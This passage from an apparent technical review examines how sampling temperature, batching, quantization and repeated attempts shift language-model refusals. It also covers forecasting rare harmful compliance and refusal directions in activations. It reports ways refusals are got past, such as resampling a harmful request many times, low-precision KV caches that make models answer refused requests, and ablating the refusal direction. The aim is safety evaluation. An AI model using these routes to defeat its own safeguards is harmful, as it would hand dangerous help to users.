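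Raising the temperature can greatly change the compliance rates for individual requests while barely changing the average. Suppose eight requests have a logit gap of 6 in favour of refusal and two have a gap of 2 in favour of compliance. At temperature 1, the model complies 0.25% of the time with each of the first eight and 88% of the time with each of the other two, for an average of 17.8%. At temperature 2, these rates become 4.7% and 73%, and the average is 18.4%. The model is now 19 times as likely to comply with each of the first eight requests but less likely to comply with the other two, so the average barely changes.

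Chouldechova and colleagues sent 100 harmful requests to Meta's Llama 2 chat models under 49 combinations of sampling settings and collected 49 replies to each request under each combination. Averaged over requests, the chance that a single reply complied stayed at about 20% except at the highest temperatures. As temperature rose, the compliance rate fell for many requests, but more of the requests that had almost never produced a compliant reply began to do so occasionally. The number of requests with at least one compliant reply in 49 therefore rose.

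In Howard and colleagues' tests of greedy refusals, the share of requests that got at least one coherent non-refusal in ten replies also grew with temperature. It grew much more slowly when their software used greedy decoding for requests it predicted the model would refuse.

In Larsen's data, flips were most common at temperature 1, but the average compliance rate was lowest there, at 3.0%. Larsen suggests that some high-temperature replies were too incoherent to count as answers. A tester who compared only the average compliance rates would conclude that temperature 1 was the safest of the four settings.

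### Why greedy replies still vary

In Larsen's study, all five greedy replies matched exactly for 73.4% of requests with Llama 3.1 but only 17.6% with Qwen 2.5. When the replies differed, the label changed for about one in five requests with Llama 3.1 and one in ten with Qwen 2.5.

The cause is again rounding. If a computer kept only three digits, its total for 100, 0.4 and 0.4 would depend on the order in which it added them. Starting with the 100, it would round 100.4 down to 100 twice and end with 100. Starting with the two small numbers, it would get 0.8, then 100.8, which it would round to 101. A graphics processor adds thousands of numbers to compute each logit, and its software chooses the order partly by the size of the batch, the group of requests processed together.

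Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty (2026), in *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*, tested whether batching changes the leading token only at near-ties. They ran Qwen2.5-0.5B, a very small model, on ordinary text, first with each text alone and then with the same text in a batch of 32. The leading token changed at 62 of 32,640 steps (0.19%). All 62 were among the 1,405 steps where the two highest logits were less than 0.05 apart in the unbatched run. Repeating the unbatched run changed nothing, so batching was the cause.

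The 0.05 threshold is specific to float16, the number format used in that test. Many models run in bfloat16, which keeps three fewer binary digits and so rounds eight times as coarsely. In a comparison of formats, batching changed 45 tokens in float16, 320 in bfloat16, and none in float32, which is much more precise but needs about twice the memory and computation. In later tests with bfloat16, a few tokens changed at gaps of up to 0.875.

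The variation also depended on text length. With 256 tokens in bfloat16, batching changed the gap at more than half of the steps, but with 512 tokens it had no effect at any tested batch size. A tester who used only 512-token texts would wrongly conclude that greedy decoding was fully repeatable.

Batching is therefore unlikely to change a refusal opener that leads by 1.5, and it won't change one that leads by 12. But greedy decoding can flip at any step of the reply, and a different word early on can change what follows. In a firm refusal, a flip might just replace "cannot" with "can't", but where warning and explaining are almost equally likely, it could determine whether the model refuses or answers.

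### Training a model to avoid near-ties

Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty also tried to reduce the number of near-ties through fine-tuning. They added a penalty to the usual training loss $L_{\text{CE}}$, which rewards the model for predicting the correct next token:

$$L = L_{\text{CE}} + \lambda \max\bigl(0,\; m - (z_{(1)} - z_{(2)})\bigr)$$

Here $z_{(1)}$ and $z_{(2)}$ are the two highest logits, $m$ is the desired gap and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty is zero once the gap reaches $m$, so it doesn't widen gaps that are already large enough. The researchers measured how much batching changed the gap, then set $m$ to twice the 99.9th percentile of that change. Smaller values of $m$ removed fewer near-ties, and larger values harmed the model's predictions more.

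They fine-tuned the chat version of the same small Qwen model on school mathematics problems, with and without the penalty. Batching changed the greedy solution for 53.8% of 256 test questions without the penalty and 38.1% with it. The penalty also reduced the number of flipped tokens from 197 to 128, but it lowered accuracy on the full test from 35.9% to 33.1%.

The penalty made flips rarer, but the median gap at the remaining flips was 0.125 in both versions, because training doesn't change how the hardware rounds. The benefit hardly carried over to other kinds of text, and a few older models in a wider comparison got worse before they got better.

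This experiment did not measure refusals, and its method would need to change before being applied to them. The penalty widens the gap between the two most likely tokens, whichever one leads. If a model narrowly favours complying with a harmful request, the penalty would strengthen that preference. A version for safety training would have to specify which response to favour.

### Do batching flips reach refusals?

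Kadadekar (2026), in *A Paired Testing Protocol for Batch-Conditioned Refusal Robustness in LLM Serving*, measured how often batching changes the substance of a response rather than just a token. The first part of the study used three models with 1 to 3 billion parameters and greedy decoding. An automatic scorer found that batching changed 0.51% of labels on safety tests and 0.14% on ordinary questions. But when Kadadekar read 63 of the apparent changes, only 17 were real. Most of the rest were reworded refusals that the scorer had mislabeled. Correcting for this reduced the estimated rate to about 0.16%.

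A second part covered 15 models and used only automatic scoring. The share of safety labels that changed ranged from zero to 2.39%, and the type of safety training did not predict which models were affected. The best predictor was how often batching changed a model's text, which had a correlation of 0.909 with how often it changed the label. In this part, 159 labels changed from compliance to refusal and 81 from refusal to compliance, so batching did not consistently favour compliance.

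There is good evidence that the order of addition causes these flips. Kadadekar reran 55 suspected cases twice, once with standard serving software and once with a setting that makes the arithmetic independent of the batch. The first run reproduced 22 label changes, and the second produced none.

These rates are far below the 4.9% to 12.0% of requests that flipped in Larsen's greedy runs. Larsen compared five replies instead of two, used three labels and did not correct the flips by hand, all of which raise the count. The difference suggests that many of Larsen's greedy flips are hedged replies near the border between labels, and few are clean reversals from refusal to compliance.

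### Batching compared with quantization

Quantization changes a model more than batching does. It stores the weights with fewer bits to save memory. At 4 bits, each weight can take only 16 values, before scaling by a factor it shares with neighbouring weights. Quantized copies are popular on laptops and phones, but developers usually safety-test the original.

In *The Noise Floor of a Quantization Comparison*, Blagojevich and Sunderland (2026) measured both effects on the same 2,400 questions. They used two models from Cloudflare that choose from a fixed list of answers, so the results concern decisions in general rather than refusals. The table shows how many answers changed.

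| What changed | 9B model | 27B model |
|---|---|---|
| Server restarted with the same settings | 0–0.83% | 0–0.92% |
| Different serving software | 0.25–0.33% | 0.54–0.67% |
| Batch size raised from 1 to 8 | 0.33% | 0.62% |
| Different routine for part of the arithmetic | 0.42% | 0.58% |
| Weights stored at 8 bits | 0.88–2.12% | 1.04–1.62% |
| Weights stored at 4 bits | 5.79% | 3.50–5.67% |

The 4-bit versions changed several times as many answers as any restart, batch or software change. At 8 bits the difference was smaller, and in three comparisons it was not statistically clear. The highest restart figures came from models already in a 4-bit format.

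Most of these changes don't show up in average scores. On a larger set of 31,275 questions, one 4-bit copy of the 27B model differed from the original by six in the total number of correct answers, yet 436 of its answers had become worse. Hua, Lotfi and Chen report a similar result for tests of social bias in *Uncertainty Drives Social Bias Changes in Quantized Large Language Models*. Up to 21% of answers changed between biased and unbiased while the overall score stayed the same, and answers the model was uncertain about were 3 to 11 times as likely to change as confident ones.

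Kaya (2026), in *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*, compared three models of 3 to 4 billion parameters with their quantized copies, using greedy decoding and tests that put refusals under pressure. In one of these tests, 3.0% to 10.1% of requests got a different label with the 8-bit copy than with the original model. The changes in the two directions nearly cancelled, so no overall rate moved by more than 1.2 percentage points.

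At 4 bits, about twice as many labels changed. Qwen2.5-3B complied 6.2 points more often in one test, while Llama-3.2-3B complied 10.3 points less often in another. Llama also refused more harmless requests written in the same style, so it had not become better at recognising harm. Qwen3-4B's compliance rate did not change significantly in either test.

Kaya then replaced the rounding errors with random errors of the same size. These shifted the models in both directions, and the shifts averaged close to zero. Scaling the real errors up or down changed the shift roughly in proportion, and reversing their sign reversed its estimated direction. The pattern of rounding errors therefore determines whether a quantized copy refuses more or less often, and testers can't infer the direction from the number of bits. Kaya's own labels suggest that the main judge undercounted harm. In the first test,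 the judge found harm in 21.1% of Qwen2.5-3B's replies, while Kaya found it in 38.3%. Much of the difference came from replies that the test cut off after 128 tokens, just as they began to comply.

The original weights can also run with a quantized cache, the store of intermediate results that a model keeps for earlier tokens. *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization* (2026) gives the share of initially refused HarmBench requests that became compliant as the cache lost precision:

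| Model | 8 bits | 4 bits | 3 bits | 2 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.9% | 0.4% | 2.6% | 91.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2.4% | 5.3% | 12.0% | 72.2% |
| DeepSeek 7B | 3.0% | 13.3% | 56.6% | 86.7% |
| Mistral 7B | 6.1% | 20.2% | 24.6% | 82.5% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 10.0% | 15.8% | 33.3% | 95.8% |

With a 4-bit cache, Mistral answered a fifth of the requests it had previously refused, but its refusal rate fell only from 35.6% to 33.4% because it also refused some requests it had previously answered. With a 3-bit cache, Llama answered 12.0% of the requests it had originally refused, yet its overall refusal rate rose.

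These losses don't always show up in general measures of quality either. In *The Channel Geometry of Refusal*, Xu, Kumarappan and Zhou found that Mistral 7B lost 15.2% of its refusals at a cache precision that raised its perplexity (a measure of how poorly it predicts text) by only 3%. Kaya cites Kadadekar's audit of quantized weights, *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* (2026), in which some methods changed refusal rates by up to 57 points, while one popular 4-bit format never changed them by more than 3.

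### Does quantization shrink the margin?

Wu, Dhiman and Koshiyama (2026) proposed a simple rule for which decisions quantization will flip. As *Sirius-Tiamat* (2026) summarises it, the margin after quantization is approximately

$$m' \approx c \cdot m + b$$

where $m$ is the original margin and $c$ is usually below one. According to Blagojevich and Sunderland, the rule predicted flip rates across 16 models with a median error of 1.0 percentage point.

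Shrinkage alone can't flip a greedy decision, because if $b$ is zero and $c$ is positive, the new margin has the same sign as the old one. But it brings every margin closer to zero, so a smaller shift or less noise can then flip the decision. Under sampling, shrinkage matters by itself. Multiplying all the logit gaps by 0.8 has the same effect as raising the temperature from 1 to 1.25, so a quantized model could give a mix of refusals and answers to the same request more often than the original does at the same temperature.

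Two studies of ordinary tasks fit this account. *ReQAT* (2026) found that 4-bit quantization lowers the probability of the leading token and raises the probabilities of the alternatives. In *HiFA4* (2026), a simple 4-bit version of the attention calculation narrowed the gap between the top two tokens even on questions that every version of the model answered correctly.

*Sirius-Tiamat* tested the rule on a small model that chooses an option in a single pass and found a different pattern. At each bit width, nearly all margins fell by a similar amount. This shift grew from 0.02 at 8 bits to 1.23 at 3 bits, and the noise around it also increased. The margins hardly shrank in proportion, as the fitted value of $c$ stayed between 0.95 and 1.01.

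*The Vulnerability Window* (2026) treats quantization as random noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ added to the margin, and leaves out shrinkage. The risk of a flip then depends on $|m|/\sigma$, the size of the original margin relative to the noise. The study tested reward models, which score replies during training, in 30 combinations of model and quantization method. In every combination, at least 88.9% of flips happened where the original margin was smaller than $2\sigma$. The noise model worked less well for chat models used as judges. For a 4-bit Qwen2.5-3B, the predicted flip rate was 23.6% and the actual rate was 37.6%.

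Under all the competing formulas, decisions with small original margins are the most likely to flip. Kaya cites one test of this on refusals, in which Razan and Shivam (2026) compared real 4-bit rounding errors with random noise in the weights. The refusals that flipped were those with the smallest first-token margins in the original model, but the noise model predicted fewer flips than occurred.

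## How likely is a failure on a request that is nearly always refused?

Most requests in Larsen's study got the same verdict in all 20 replies. A model that refused a request all 20 times still has a small chance of answering it, because softmax gives every possible reply some probability unless the software discards unlikely tokens. Small chances matter because popular chatbots receive far more requests than any test contains.

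### From one reply to many

A request's elicitation probability describes a single reply. The aggregate risk is the chance that at least one of $n$ replies shows the unwanted behaviour, which for a harmful request means answering it. If the $i$-th request has elicitation probability $p_i$ and the replies are independent,

$$\text{aggregate risk} = 1 - \prod_{i=1}^{n}(1 - p_i)$$

Each factor $1 - p_i$ is the chance that one reply is safe, and the product is the chance that all $n$ replies are safe. The $n$ requests can be different or the same one repeated.

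Suppose a model answers a certain harmful request once in 1,000 replies on average. The chance of 1,000 safe replies in a row is $0.999^{1000}$, or 37%, so the chance of at least one failure is 63%. A tester who sampled 20 replies would see only refusals 98% of the time.

Suppose a tester samples 100 replies to one request and sees no failures. If the true failure rate were 3%, this would still happen about 5% of the time, so at 95% confidence the tester can't rule out a rate of almost 3%. In general, $n$ replies without a failure rule out rates above roughly $3/n$. Showing that a request fails less than once in 1,000 replies takes about 3,000 replies without a failure, and showing less than once in a million takes about 3 million. In the two-option example at temperature 1, confirming each extra 2.3 of logit gap takes ten times as many replies.

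When requests differ in elicitation probability, a few of them can account for most of the aggregate risk. For example, if 9,990 of 10,000 requests have an elicitation probability of one in a million and the other ten have a probability of 2%, the aggregate risk with one reply to each request is 19%. Without those ten, it would be 1%.

### Forecasting from the ten highest probabilities

A small test will probably miss the few requests that are most likely to produce a failure. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) presents a method for estimating the highest failure probabilities in a much larger set of requests.

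The researchers started with 19 questions about dangerous chemicals and biological agents. For each question, a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet that Anthropic had tuned only to be helpful wrote 100,000 requests meant to get the answer. The researchers then took 100 to 1,000 of these requests as a test set and tried to predict the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others.

In most of the experiments, the unwanted behaviour was producing one fixed sentence that contained the answer. The researchers could calculate the probability of that sentence from the model's output scores in a single pass, so they could measure tiny probabilities without sampling millions of replies. However, this method misses replies that give the same information in other words.

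The forecast has three steps. The first converts each elicitation probability $p$ into a score:

$$\psi = -\ln(-\ln p)$$

The score rises with $p$ and has no upper or lower limit, so every point on a line drawn through the scores corresponds to a probability between 0 and 1.

The second step fits the line. Let $S(\psi)$ be the share of requests that score above $\psi$. In a test set of 1,000 requests, $S$ is about 1 in 1,000 at the highest score and 1 in 100 at the tenth highest. Extreme value theory, a branch of statistics, shows that under fairly general conditions the largest of many random values follows one of three types of distribution. Jones and colleagues assume the type called Gumbel, whose upper tail shrinks exponentially. The logarithm of $S$ then falls along a straight line at high scores:

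$$\ln S(\psi) = a\psi + b$$

They estimate $a$ and $b$ by ordinary least squares, using only the ten highest scores because typical requests provide little information about extreme ones. The value of $a$ is negative.

The last step extends the line. Among $n$ requests, the highest score should be near the point where $S = 1/n$. Solving for that score and converting it back to a probability gives

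$$\psi_n = -\frac{\ln n + b}{a}, \qquad p_n = e^{-e^{-\psi_n}}$$

So $-\ln p_n$ falls as a power of $n$. For example, suppose the line puts the highest elicitation probability at $10^{-6}$ among 100 requests and $10^{-4}$ among 1,000. The exponent shrinks by a third, from 6 to 4, and by another third with each further tenfold increase in requests. The forecast is about $10^{-2.7}$, or 0.2%, among 10,000 requests and about $10^{-1.8}$, or 1.7%, among 100,000. A tester who never saw a probability above 1 in 10,000 would therefore predict that one of the 100,000 requests gets an answer about once in 60 replies.

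### How accurate are the forecasts?

Jones and colleagues tested the method on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the base versions of both. They compared it with a simpler forecast that fits a normal distribution to all the scores instead of a line to the top ten. The table gives the average error in powers of ten, so an error of 1 means the forecast was wrong by a factor of ten.

| Quantity forecast | Line through top ten | Normal distribution |
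|---|---|---|
| Highest elicitation probability | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Share of requests above a set probability | 0.8 | 3.7 |
| Aggregate risk | 1.3 | 2.5 |

An error of 1.7 orders of magnitude is a factor of 50, so these forecasts are rough. For the highest elicitation probability, 72% of forecasts were within a factor of ten of the truth. If that percentage and the average error cover the same forecasts, the other 28% must have missed by a factor of more than 3,000 on average (taking the average in powers of ten). Using 1,000 test requests instead of 100 reduced the average error by 0.68.

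For safety, a forecast that is too low is worse than one that is too high. The line through the top ten underestimated the highest elicitation probability 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the normal distribution. An unbiased method would do so half the time, so this one leans toward caution, but a developer who relied on it would still have underestimated the risk in about a third of cases.

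These figures mix models that refuse with base models without refusal training. A smaller experiment on Claude 3.5 Haiku is closer to a test of refusals. The researchers sampled at least 100 replies to each of 10,000 requests and counted the replies that contained a key term from the answer. They kept only the questions for which every request in a sample of 100 had an elicitation probability below 0.5. The forecasts of the highest probability were off by 0.17 on average, and 75% of them were right about whether it would pass 0.5. But a model can mention a key term while refusing, so some of the counted failures may have been refusals.

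### Why the requests must come from the same source

The method assumes that the test requests and the later requests are random draws from the same distribution. The fitted line describes how quickly high scores become rare in that distribution, and a different group of users could produce a different line. If the test requests come from curious amateurs and the later ones from chemists who know which details to ask for, the ten highest test scores are a poor basis for estimating the highest score in deployment.

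In the experiments, one model wrote all the requests for a question from the same instructions, so the assumption held by design. Real users change their wording when a model refuses, and they find new uses for it over time. Developers can make test requests more like real ones by drawing them from past traffic or a trial release. But old traffic can't include methods people haven't invented yet.

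Even with a perfect match, the test set may be too small to show how the tail behaves. A straight line can be fitted to any ten points, even if the true curve bends further out. The researchers checked forecasts only up to about 1,000 times the size of the test set. Forecasting from 1,000 test requests to a billion real ones would mean extrapolating by a factor of a million, about 1,000 times further than they checked.

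### Why repeated attempts can follow a power law

Most examples so far involve one reply to each of many different requests, but a persistent user might send the same request many times. If the request's elicitation probability is $p$, the chance of getting no answer in $k$ attempts is $(1-p)^k$, which shrinks exponentially as $k$ grows.

Averages over many requests often shrink much more slowly. Earlier studies of mathematics problems and of attempts to defeat refusals had found that

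$$-\ln(\text{average success rate after } k \text{ attempts}) \approx a k^{-b}$$

Once most requests have succeeded at least once, the left side is close to the share of requests that have never succeeded. Under a power law, that share falls by the same factor each time the number of attempts grows tenfold. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, showed that this can happen even when each request's chance of success on a single attempt stays fixed, if those chances vary widely enough across requests.

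Suppose that a third of requests have an elicitation probability of 10%, a third 1% and a third 0.1%. The table gives the share that have not yet produced a failure.

| Attempts | 10% group | 1% group | 0.1% group | All requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 35% | 90% | 99% | 75% |
| 100 | under 0.01% | 37% | 90% | 42% |
| 1,000 | 0% | under 0.01% | 37% | 12% |
| 10,000 | 0% | 0% | under 0.01% | under 0.01% |

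Each group shrinks quickly once the number of attempts is large enough, but the overall share falls slowly because a more resistant group remains. After 1,000 attempts, no more resistant group is left to slow the decline, so the overall share falls quickly too. The slow decline would continue if there were always another group with an even smaller probability of failure.

Schaeffer and colleagues proved that a power law with exponent $b$ appears if the density of requests near $p = 0$ is proportional to $p^{b-1}$, and that under mild conditions nothing else produces it. If the probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, for instance, the density is constant, so $b = 1$. The average share without a failure is then

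$$\int_0^1 (1-p)^k \, dp = \frac{1}{k+1}$$

which is about 1% after 100 attempts and 0.1% after 1,000.

They checked this account on existing data for 159 HarmBench requests. The attempts altered the requests, so the probabilities are not those of plain requests. For most of the models, which included versions of Claude, GPT-4 and Gemini, many requests had very small success probabilities and the average success rate followed a power law. Llama 3 8B was an exception because every request succeeded within the allowed attempts. It therefore had no long tail of resistant requests, and its average success rate rose faster than a power law.

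The exponent also describes how margins vary between requests. In the two-option example at temperature 1, a request with a large gap $g$ has an elicitation probability of about $e^{-g}$. A power law with exponent $b$ then implies that the share of requests with a gap above $g$ falls in proportion to $e^{-bg}$. If $b$ were 0.5, this share would halve each time $g$ increased by about 1.4.

Sampling can't directly measure the smallest probabilities, since 1,000 attempts are too few to distinguish a chance of 1 in 100,000 from one of 1 in a million. Schaeffer and colleagues instead count the requests that never succeeded and fit a distribution that puts the same share of requests in the range too small to measure. On artificial data with a known exponent, this method's relative error was about one-tenth that of fitting a line to the success curve.

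The power law depends on the smallest elicitation probabilities, while the forecast by Jones and colleagues depends on the largest. A developer needs the power law if the concern is one persistent user with a particular request, and mainly needs the forecast if the concern is millions of users who each ask once.

### What repeated tests have found

*Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (Broadwater, 2026) applies an engineering method to safety tests, in which testers run a part under stress to bring out rare faults. Broadwater took 90 requests from AIR-BENCH 2024, a set based on regulations and company policies. Four models answered each request three times at temperature 0, as in an ordinary benchmark, and then up to 100 times.

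Two of the models looked almost equally safe in the ordinary test. Gemma 3N E4B scored 0.978 out of 1 and GPT-OSS-20B scored 0.989. In the longer test, 19.5% of Gemma's replies counted as failures, compared with 7.8% of GPT-OSS's. The comparison depends heavily on what counts as a failure:

| Replies counted as failures | Gemma 3N E4B | GPT-OSS-20B |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 5.4% | 1.3% |
| Harmful, or no explicit refusal | 19.5% | 1.7% |
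| Harmful, no explicit refusal, or incoherent | 19.5% | 7.8% |

The middle row includes some replies that gave no dangerous help, because the judge had instructions to mark a safe reply to a harmful request as a failure unless the reply explicitly refused. Most of GPT-OSS's failures in the last row were incoherent text, which has little to do with its refusal margin.

The contrast between the two tests must come largely from a difference in scoring or in how the study combined the scores. Broadwater attributes it to the number of replies, but asking the same questions more often makes an average more precise without changing its expected value. Under the study's scoring, which gives half a point for a reply without an explicit refusal, Gemma's label rates in the longer test imply a score of about 0.88, not 0.978.

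*Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (Broadwater, 2026), a shorter paper on the same project, supports this reading. It found an average failure rate of 14.4% across the four models with only three replies per request. It gives the number of requests as about 225, while Broadwater's longer paper gives 90. The papers also disagree about temperature. The shorter one reports that failures rise with temperature, while the longer one finds little change in three models and a drop from about 8% to 3% in GPT-OSS.

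The extra replies still help find requests that fail only occasionally. For every model, the share of requests with no failures was lower in the longer test. Broadwater reports that most estimates settled after 20 to 50 replies, which is enough for failure rates of several percent. But a stable estimate of zero can still be wrong, because a request that fails once in 1,000 replies has a 95% chance of producing no failures in 50.

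### How judge errors build up

Repeated sampling gives the model more chances to fail and the judge more chances to make a mistake. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, sent 50 unaltered AdvBench requests to Llama 2 7B, 100 times each at temperature 0.8. They counted a request as a success if at least one reply passed as an answer, and the result depended on who judged:

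| Judge | Requests with at least one success |
|---|---|
| Search for refusal phrases | 100% |
| Trained classifier | 80% |
| Qwen3-30B with written criteria | 50% |
| Informal check by a person | about 42% |

When the researchers sampled one reply per request, none of the three automatic judges found a success. Compared with the person's estimate, the phrase search overstated success by a factor of about 2.4, the classifier by 1.9 and the language model by 1.2. Some replies that passed were incoherent and only repeated words from the request.

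Rare judge errors add up here just as they do when counting flips. If a judge randomly mislabels 1% of safe replies as successes, a request that the model always refuses has a 63% chance of being counted as a success at least once in 100 replies. Keeping that chance below 5% requires an error rate of about 1 in 2,000, and a few hundred labelled replies are too few to show that a judge is this accurate.

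The 42% figure is approximate because it is the person's informal estimate and rests on one subjective standard. If it is roughly right, Llama 2 answered about 21 of the 50 requests at least once without rewording. The other 29 could have elicitation probabilities of up to about 3% each. Llama 2 is an old model, so these rates are weak evidence about current models, but the judging problem applies to any model that fails rarely.

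### What system cards report

Developers publish safety results for new models in system cards. Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4.1 reports that 98.76% of replies to requests that violated its usage policy were harmless, with a margin of error of 0.29 percentage points. *Section 8*, a third-party summary of the card for Claude Mythos Preview, gives 97.84% for that model, 1.4 points below Claude Opus 4.6. In July 2026, Anthropic described the newer Claude Opus 5's harmless response rates on single harmful requests as high. In September, it called the results for Claude Mythos 5.1 mixed compared with those for Claude Mythos 5.

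Harmless responses include safe partial answers as well as refusals. The rates are hard to compare across system cards because Anthropic updated some of its requests for Opus 4.1, and added a category and rearranged others in the tests for Mythos Preview.

Like any refusal rate, these averages don't show how the failures are distributed across requests. The 1.24% of Opus 4.1's replies that failed could all come from a few requests that always fail. Alternatively, every request could fail 1.24% of the time, which corresponds to a logit gap of about 4.4. A user who sent any one of them 100 times would then have a 71% chance of getting at least one harmful reply.

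A model that gave harmless replies to all 1,000 different requests in a test could still have an average failure rate as high as 0.3%. At that rate, it would fail on about 3,000 of a million similar requests.

The rate also depends on the system around the model. Anthropic found that Opus 5 handled harmful requests better on claude.ai, where a system prompt includes safety instructions, than through the API without a system prompt. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that the two products are the same underlying model, but Fable has stronger safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology. Some safeguards are separate classifiers that block a request regardless of what the model would have written, so a product can have a very high refusal rate even if its model refuses by a narrow margin.

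Developers could partly answer this question by sampling each test request a few hundred times and publishing the highest failure rates along with the average. Those rates would show whether failures cluster on a few requests, and outsiders could use the ten highest to forecast failures across a larger number of similar requests.

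## Where do internal states lie relative to the refusal boundary?

Showing that a request rarely fails can take thousands of sampled replies. A tester who can read the model's activations could try to avoid this sampling, because a single pass over the request shows where it lies in activation space before the model begins to reply. Measuring the request's distance from the boundary requires a direction to measure along and a point to measure from, and research since 2024 has made both harder to choose.

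### One coordinate per request

The usual choice is the refusal direction of Arditi and colleagues. If $H$ is a set of harmful requests, $N$ is a set of harmless ones and $h(x)$ is the activation for request $x$ at a chosen layer and token, the direction is

$$r = \mu_H - \mu_N = \frac{1}{|H|}\sum_{x \in H} h(x) \; - \; \frac{1}{|N|}\sum_{x \in N} h(x)$$

Dividing $r$ by its length gives a unit vector $\hat{r}$. The projection $s(x) = \hat{r} \cdot h(x)$ reduces an activation of several thousand numbers to a single coordinate. If harmful requests average 10 on this coordinate and harmless ones average 2, the midpoint is 6. Requests at 9 and 6.5 are both on the refusal side of the midpoint, at distances of 3 and 0.5.

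Adding the direction induces refusal, and Arditi and colleagues found that removing it suppresses refusal in 13 open chat models, so the coordinate has some influence on the reply. But the midpoint is only a convention, because the formula doesn't include any information about where the model switches from answering to refusing. The coordinate also depends on where the tester reads it. The researchers computed a candidate direction for every layer and for each template token between the end of the instruction and the start of the reply, and some candidates were more effective than others.

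### Recognising harm and deciding to refuse

The formula for the "refusal direction" sorts requests by whether they are harmful, although the name implies that the direction captures whether the model refuses. Harmfulness and refusal coincide for most requests. To tell them apart, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, used harmful requests that a model answered and harmless ones that it refused.

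At the last token of the user's instruction, activations grouped by harmfulness. At the last token of the whole prompt, which includes the template's closing markers, they grouped by whether the model was about to refuse or answer, so harmful requests that the model would answer lay among the harmless ones it would answer.

The researchers then tested whether the two directions have different effects, as they explain in a LessWrong post also called *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*. They followed a harmless instruction with a question about whether it could cause harm, and the model had to reply "Certainly" or "No". Steering along the harmfulness direction changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly". Steering along the refusal direction generally left the answer at "No", so the model's judgment of the instruction had not changed.

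A reader of the post objected that answering "No" is different from declining to answer. The researchers replied that the refusal direction may work shallowly, by directly producing words found in refusals. If so, a state's position along that direction is more like a logit gap than a measure of how firm the decision to refuse is.

There are then at least two distances to measure, how far a request is from being treated as harmless and how far it is from being answered. A request can be far on the harmful side of the first boundary and still be answered. *Quantifying Large Language Model Attacks Through the Lens of Model Cognition* reports classifiers that recognise harmful prompts from activations with up to 99% accuracy, even when the model goes on to comply. A tester who used such a classifier's score as a refusal margin would give wide margins to requests that the model answers.

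The overlap between the harmfulness and refusal directions varies by layer. *HARC* (2026) compared them throughout Llama 3.1 8B and found that they diverge most in the late layers. The same general structure appeared in five model families.

Comparing refused harmful requests with answered ones removes most of the confusion between harm and refusal, but it leaves a much weaker signal. Xu made this comparison in a Dartmouth College thesis and found that the signal-to-noise ratio peaked at 0.275, at layer 9. A detector that used activations from early in the reply had an AUC of 0.960 but an average precision of 0.587. It ranked most answered requests above most refused ones, but no threshold could catch nearly all the answered requests without many false alarms.

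### Several directions and perhaps one boundary

Models also refuse for reasons other than harm. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) computed a separate direction for each of 11 sets of requests. Some sets contained requests for hate speech or help with crimes. Others contained requests that were too incomplete to answer, needed abilities the model lacks, or treated it as a person with a body. In Gemma 2 9B, two directions were typically about 53 to 66 degrees apart (a cosine similarity of 0.4 to 0.6), and several pairs were close to perpendicular.

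A request's coordinate therefore depends on which kind of refusal the direction comes from. If an activation moves 10 units along the hate-speech direction, its coordinate along another direction that has a cosine similarity of 0.5 with the first rises by only 5.

Yet steering along any of the 11 directions had much the same effect. As the strength increased, refusals of harmful and harmless requests rose together, and at the highest reported strengths Gemma refused at least 92% of both. The wording of the refusals differed. For instance, one direction produced replies about being an AI without a body, while another produced moral objections. The similarity at high strength is weak evidence by itself, because all directions that make a model refuse everything will look alike. The stronger evidence is that the two refusal rates also rose together at lower strengths, although the directions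 for incomplete and unsupported requests took effect a little more gradually.

Joad and colleagues explain the pattern with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites each activation as a sum of a few features. A small core of features was active in all kinds of refusal, and a larger number were active only in particular styles or subjects. Each of the 11 directions seems to be a different mixture of features that includes the core.

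Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, searched for whole regions of directions that affect refusal. Such a region is a cone, the set of all sums

$$\lambda_1 b_1 + \lambda_2 b_2 + \dots + \lambda_n b_n, \qquad \lambda_i \geq 0$$

where the vectors $b_i$ are perpendicular to each other. They found cones with up to five dimensions in every model they tested from the Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 families. The effect weakened as they added dimensions, and it weakened faster in the smaller Qwen models.

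Neither result rules out a single flat boundary. Suppose the boundary is a plane and the shortest path to it is $d$ units long. A direction that has a positive cosine $c$ with this path reaches the plane after $d/c$ units. Five perpendicular directions can each have a cosine of $1/\sqrt{5}$, or about 0.45, with the shortest path, so all five would cross the same plane and change the reply after about $2.2d$ units.

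Wollschläger and colleagues showed that perpendicular directions need not be independent, since suppressing one direction also weakened a perpendicular one in later layers. They therefore counted two directions as independent only if suppressing either left the other just as strong at every layer they examined. Several directions met this standard and still affected refusal, though each new one had less effect than the last. In Gemma 2 2B, the combined effect grew as the researchers included more directions. They optimised every direction toward the same set of target replies, which may have kept them from finding more varied mechanisms.

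Independent mechanisms are a bigger problem for the idea of one distance. Suppose a model refuses whenever signal $a$ or signal $b$ is above 2, and a request has $a = 5$ and $b = 4$. A tester who reads only $a$ would report a margin of 3, but lowering $a$ by 3 would not stop the refusal because $b$ would still be above 2. The shortest route to an answer lowers both signals to 2, where the boundary has a corner. The length of that route is $\sqrt{3^2 + 2^2}$, or about 3.6 units, which a tester could not calculate from either signal alone.

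### Distances in 23 languages

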